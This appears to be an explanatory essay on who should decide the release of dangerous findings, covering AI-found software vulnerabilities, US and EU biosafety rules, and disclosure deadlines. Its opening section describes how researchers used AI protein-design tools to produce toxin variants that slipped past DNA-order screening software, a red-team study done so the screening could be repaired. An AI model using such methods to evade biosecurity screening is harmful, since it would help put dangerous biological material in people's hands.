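Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous orders. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft discovered a weakness in these checks while preparing a case study for a workshop. Freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software might no longer recognise orders for them, according to a Microsoft podcast with three of the researchers.

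A team used AI to generate altered versions of proteins and another AI tool to predict which would probably still work, then sent the designs to four developers of screening software. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the software failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, but that each updated version missed only a few percent. A computer's prediction of a protein's shape doesn't prove that the protein would be toxic, so the test can't show how many of the missed designs were real threats.

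Wittmann and his colleagues published the study in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after finding the problem. They described the weakness and the repair but did not publish the most sensitive data, such as the designs for potential toxins. Researchers who want this data have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants say who they are and what they want the data for, biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they may use it.

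This arrangement has clear advantages over what happened in 2012. The screening companies could repair their software before the weakness became public. Other scientists know what the team found, and those with a good reason can ask to check it. In 2012 the NSABB had called for this kind of controlled access, but nobody had built it, so the board had to choose between cutting the papers for almost everyone and publishing them for everyone.

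IBBIS's right to decide is a weaker part of the arrangement. The researchers themselves chose what to restrict and who would guard it. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is one of the study's authors. Another author, James Diggans, is a vice president at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and chairs an industry group for DNA manufacturers. Their expertise is a good reason to involve them, and nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated any applicant unfairly. But no law gives IBBIS this role, so a scientist it refuses has no obvious authority to appeal to. The people who would suffer if the data leaked, or if an overcautious refusal delayed a better screening method, also have no say.

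IBBIS could easily fix part of this by publishing how many requests it refuses and why, and by letting an outside panel hear appeals. A government could also give IBBIS a formal mandate, but other governments might then object to one country controlling the data.

The screening that the study improved also began as a private practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s for DNA companies to use voluntarily. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a law to require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). For now, the United States promotes screening mainly through conditions on research funding. Harvard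 Medical School tells its researchers that, by 13 July 2027, recipients of federal funds must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. This requirement does not apply to customers who pay with private money.

### Software flaws found by AI

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break into a system, steal data or make it crash. Telling the world about one helps both defenders and attackers. Security researchers therefore follow a routine called coordinated disclosure:

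1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor that sells the software or, if the software is open-source, to the people who maintain it.
2. The vendor or maintainer confirms the flaw and writes a repair, called a patch.
3. The finder publishes the flaw after 90 days, even if there is no patch.
4. If a patch comes out sooner, the finder usually publishes about 45 days after it, so that users have time to install it.

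Anthropic describes the 90-day and 45-day periods as the industry's longstanding convention. The deadline matters because without it a vendor could ignore a flaw for years while its customers remained exposed. It also gives the finder considerable power over a company that never agreed to it.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026, strained this routine by finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own code before others had a similar tool. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists the company's support as $100 million in usage credits for the members and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. According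 to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said at the launch that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential bugs the model had found.

Software flaws are still repaired much more slowly than they are found. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
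| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without independent review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so most of the reports probably describe real bugs, though the firms did not check the larger group that Anthropic reported directly. Anthropic also says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because people cannot process them fast enough. Sending them all at once would overwhelm maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, but maintainers can't protect anyone from these flaws until someone tells them.

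Anthropic keeps a public ledger of coded fingerprints, each computed from the details of one flaw. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the company publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Scientists in a priority dispute could use the same method to show what they knew on a certain date without revealing it, although outsiders can verify only the date when a fingerprint first appeared online.

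#### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic will shorten the wait before publishing flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or the release of a patch if that comes first. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline passes. After a patch, it will generally wait another 30 days before releasing full technical details.

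Better AI is an argument for shorter disclosure deadlines. Suppose attackers have a 0.1% chance each day of finding a certain flaw by themselves. After 90 days, there is about a 9% chance that they have found it, so secrecy is working fairly well. If AI tools raise the daily chance to 1%, the chance that they have found it is about 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. By then, secrecy mainly keeps users from learning about a flaw they could have protected themselves against.

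The calculation leaves out the maintainers. If they can't write a patch in 30 days, publication reveals the flaw to attackers who had not yet found it. Anthropic hopes to avoid this by suggesting patches where it can and agreeing with each project on how many reports the project can handle. Only 12% of the reported flaws have been patched so far, so it is hard to be confident that this will be enough.

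#### Who hears first?

Anthropic largely decides the order in which people learn about these flaws. It chose the Glasswing members, and it decides which candidates the outside firms review first. Maintainers have a strong claim to hear first because they can repair the software, but that doesn't settle who should hear next. Before a patch exists, a hospital might want to disconnect a vulnerable machine, and a financial regulator might want to warn banks.

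The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators complained in private about findings staying within a group that excluded most of them. Members may now share findings more widely, which is a sensible change, but each member still chooses whom to tell.

A finder can reasonably keep a flaw secret for a few weeks while a maintainer works on it, since someone has to act before a public authority can. Letting one company decide for months which industries get a head start is harder to justify, particularly when early access may also win it customers. A national cybersecurity agency could set the order instead, using published criteria such as how many people depend on the software and how badly an attack would hurt them. But governments also have a conflict of interest, because intelligence agencies sometimes keep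 flaws secret to use them. A coordinator with no spying role and with members from several countries would be a better choice.

### The rules in force in late 2026

American rules on hazardous biology have been unsettled since May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump ordered officials on 5 May to revise or replace, within 120 days, a policy that was due to take effect the next day. Reason (2025) found in September that the deadlines had passed without a new policy. The government issued one on 20 July 2026 and published it eight days later.

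The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project might have such a result, the lead researcher must say so in writing, and the university must assess the risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the agency that would fund the work, within 90 days if possible. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

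Who decides about a hazardous result therefore depends heavily on who paid for the research. The table follows the United States Government's (2026) text.

| Situation | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A project that would make a biological agent more dangerous asks for federal money | The policy has already decided against funding it |
| A project that might do so asks for federal money | The funding agency, after the national body's review |
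| A federally funded university does such work with private money | The university, which must report it every year |
| A company that takes no federal money does such work | The company, which the government encourages to set up similar oversight |
| A person or AI agent designs a biological agent only on a computer | Whoever runs the project, unless it involves a country, institution or person on an American list of concern |
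| A journal receives a worrying manuscript | The editors, who "could consider" a stricter review |

The computer-only case matters most for AI research agents. The policy does not prohibit creating a design on a computer, but it applies once someone proposes to make that design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for its use.

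This exception is reasonable as a rule about research, but somebody should still have the power to delay publication. A defender of the exception can say that banning such work would also stop the design of vaccines, and that the laboratory is a natural place to check because a design can't infect anyone until it is built there. But whoever has the design can publish it before anyone proposes to build it, and another laboratory could then build it without asking for federal money.

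The policy also would not cover the antibiotic team's list of poisons, because it applies to microorganisms, other infectious material and toxins of biological origin, and the poisons are synthetic chemicals that an agent invented. Other laws restrict making and using chemical weapons, but the team could probably post the list online without asking anyone.

#### Outside the United States

Several rules elsewhere apply to a dangerous result whether a person or an AI system produced it. The EU restricts exports of listed technologies, including some technical information, and the Dutch government used this kind of law against Fouchier's manuscript. Britain has similar controls. These rules depend mainly on where information is going, and they exempt basic scientific research and information that is already public.

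The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids member states to develop or stockpile biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but it does not create an office to rule on scientific papers. For software, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. These reporting duties, which were due to begin in September 2026, apply however the manufacturer learned of the flaw, but they do not specify whom an AI developer that found it should inform first.

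The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems, and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from them. It does not name anyone who must decide whether to publish a dangerous finding that a model has already produced. Neither does the American policy when the work is private and stays on a computer. The developer or the user then decides because they have the file, which is no better a reason than having produced the finding.

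### Central review or openness?

Putting one public body in charge would fill that gap, but it can also hold up research, as it has in the United States. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and they remained paused after the new policy came out, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists quoted in the article point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers that such work would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements.

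Vague rules can also deter work that no reviewer would have stopped. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the immunologist Gigi Gronvall, who thinks the policy is meant to discourage anything to do with infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks officials could apply it too loosely or too tightly. The American Society for Microbiology warns that stopping some of the research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026).

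Secrecy is also a problem. The new body must publish an annual report, but it may leave out anything that would compromise security, so outsiders may again be unable to judge its reasons. Capture is another problem, because the agencies that fund the research set up the body and each makes the final decision on its own grants. The members must have no conflicts of interest and must include experts in security, ethics and public health, but none of them has to represent the patients or neighbours who would bear the risk.

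The best argument for central review is that a decision to withhold a result can be reversed, unlike its release. The NSABB's first recommendation delayed two papers by some months, and the board later reversed it. If the journals had published everything in December 2011 and the dissenters had turned out to be right, no later vote would have helped. Withholding can also do permanent harm, since people may die in an outbreak that the findings would have helped contain, but the people in charge can keep reconsidering the decision.

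Leaving the decision to each discoverer has another weakness, which gets worse as AI agents spread. Suppose ten laboratories use similar agents and all find the same dangerous design. Each is careful and has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for the other nine, even if nine out of ten experts would have advised against publishing.

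A single reviewer avoids this problem, but its mistakes affect everybody. If it is too cautious, all ten laboratories have to withhold a result that might have saved lives. This is a good reason to require the reviewer to explain its decisions, allow appeals, and limit its powers to the few results that could do severe and irreversible harm. Most findings by AI agents, including most in biology, should never come before it.

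A deadline like the one used in coordinated disclosure could limit delay for the rest. Someone who finds a software flaw can promise to publish the details after 90 days because a patch will usually have made them much less useful to attackers by then. Similarly, Wittmann's team could publish its main findings because the screening companies had updated their software. No comparable repair exists for a virus that spreads easily among people, so an automatic publication date would be reckless. The deadline could apply to the reviewers instead. A laboratory or developer that finds something dangerous would hold it back and report it, and the reviewers would have 90 days to release it, restrict it to approved researchers, or extend the hold and publish their reasons. If they missed the deadline, the result would stay private, but an appeal panel chosen by neither the discoverer nor the funder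 would take over.
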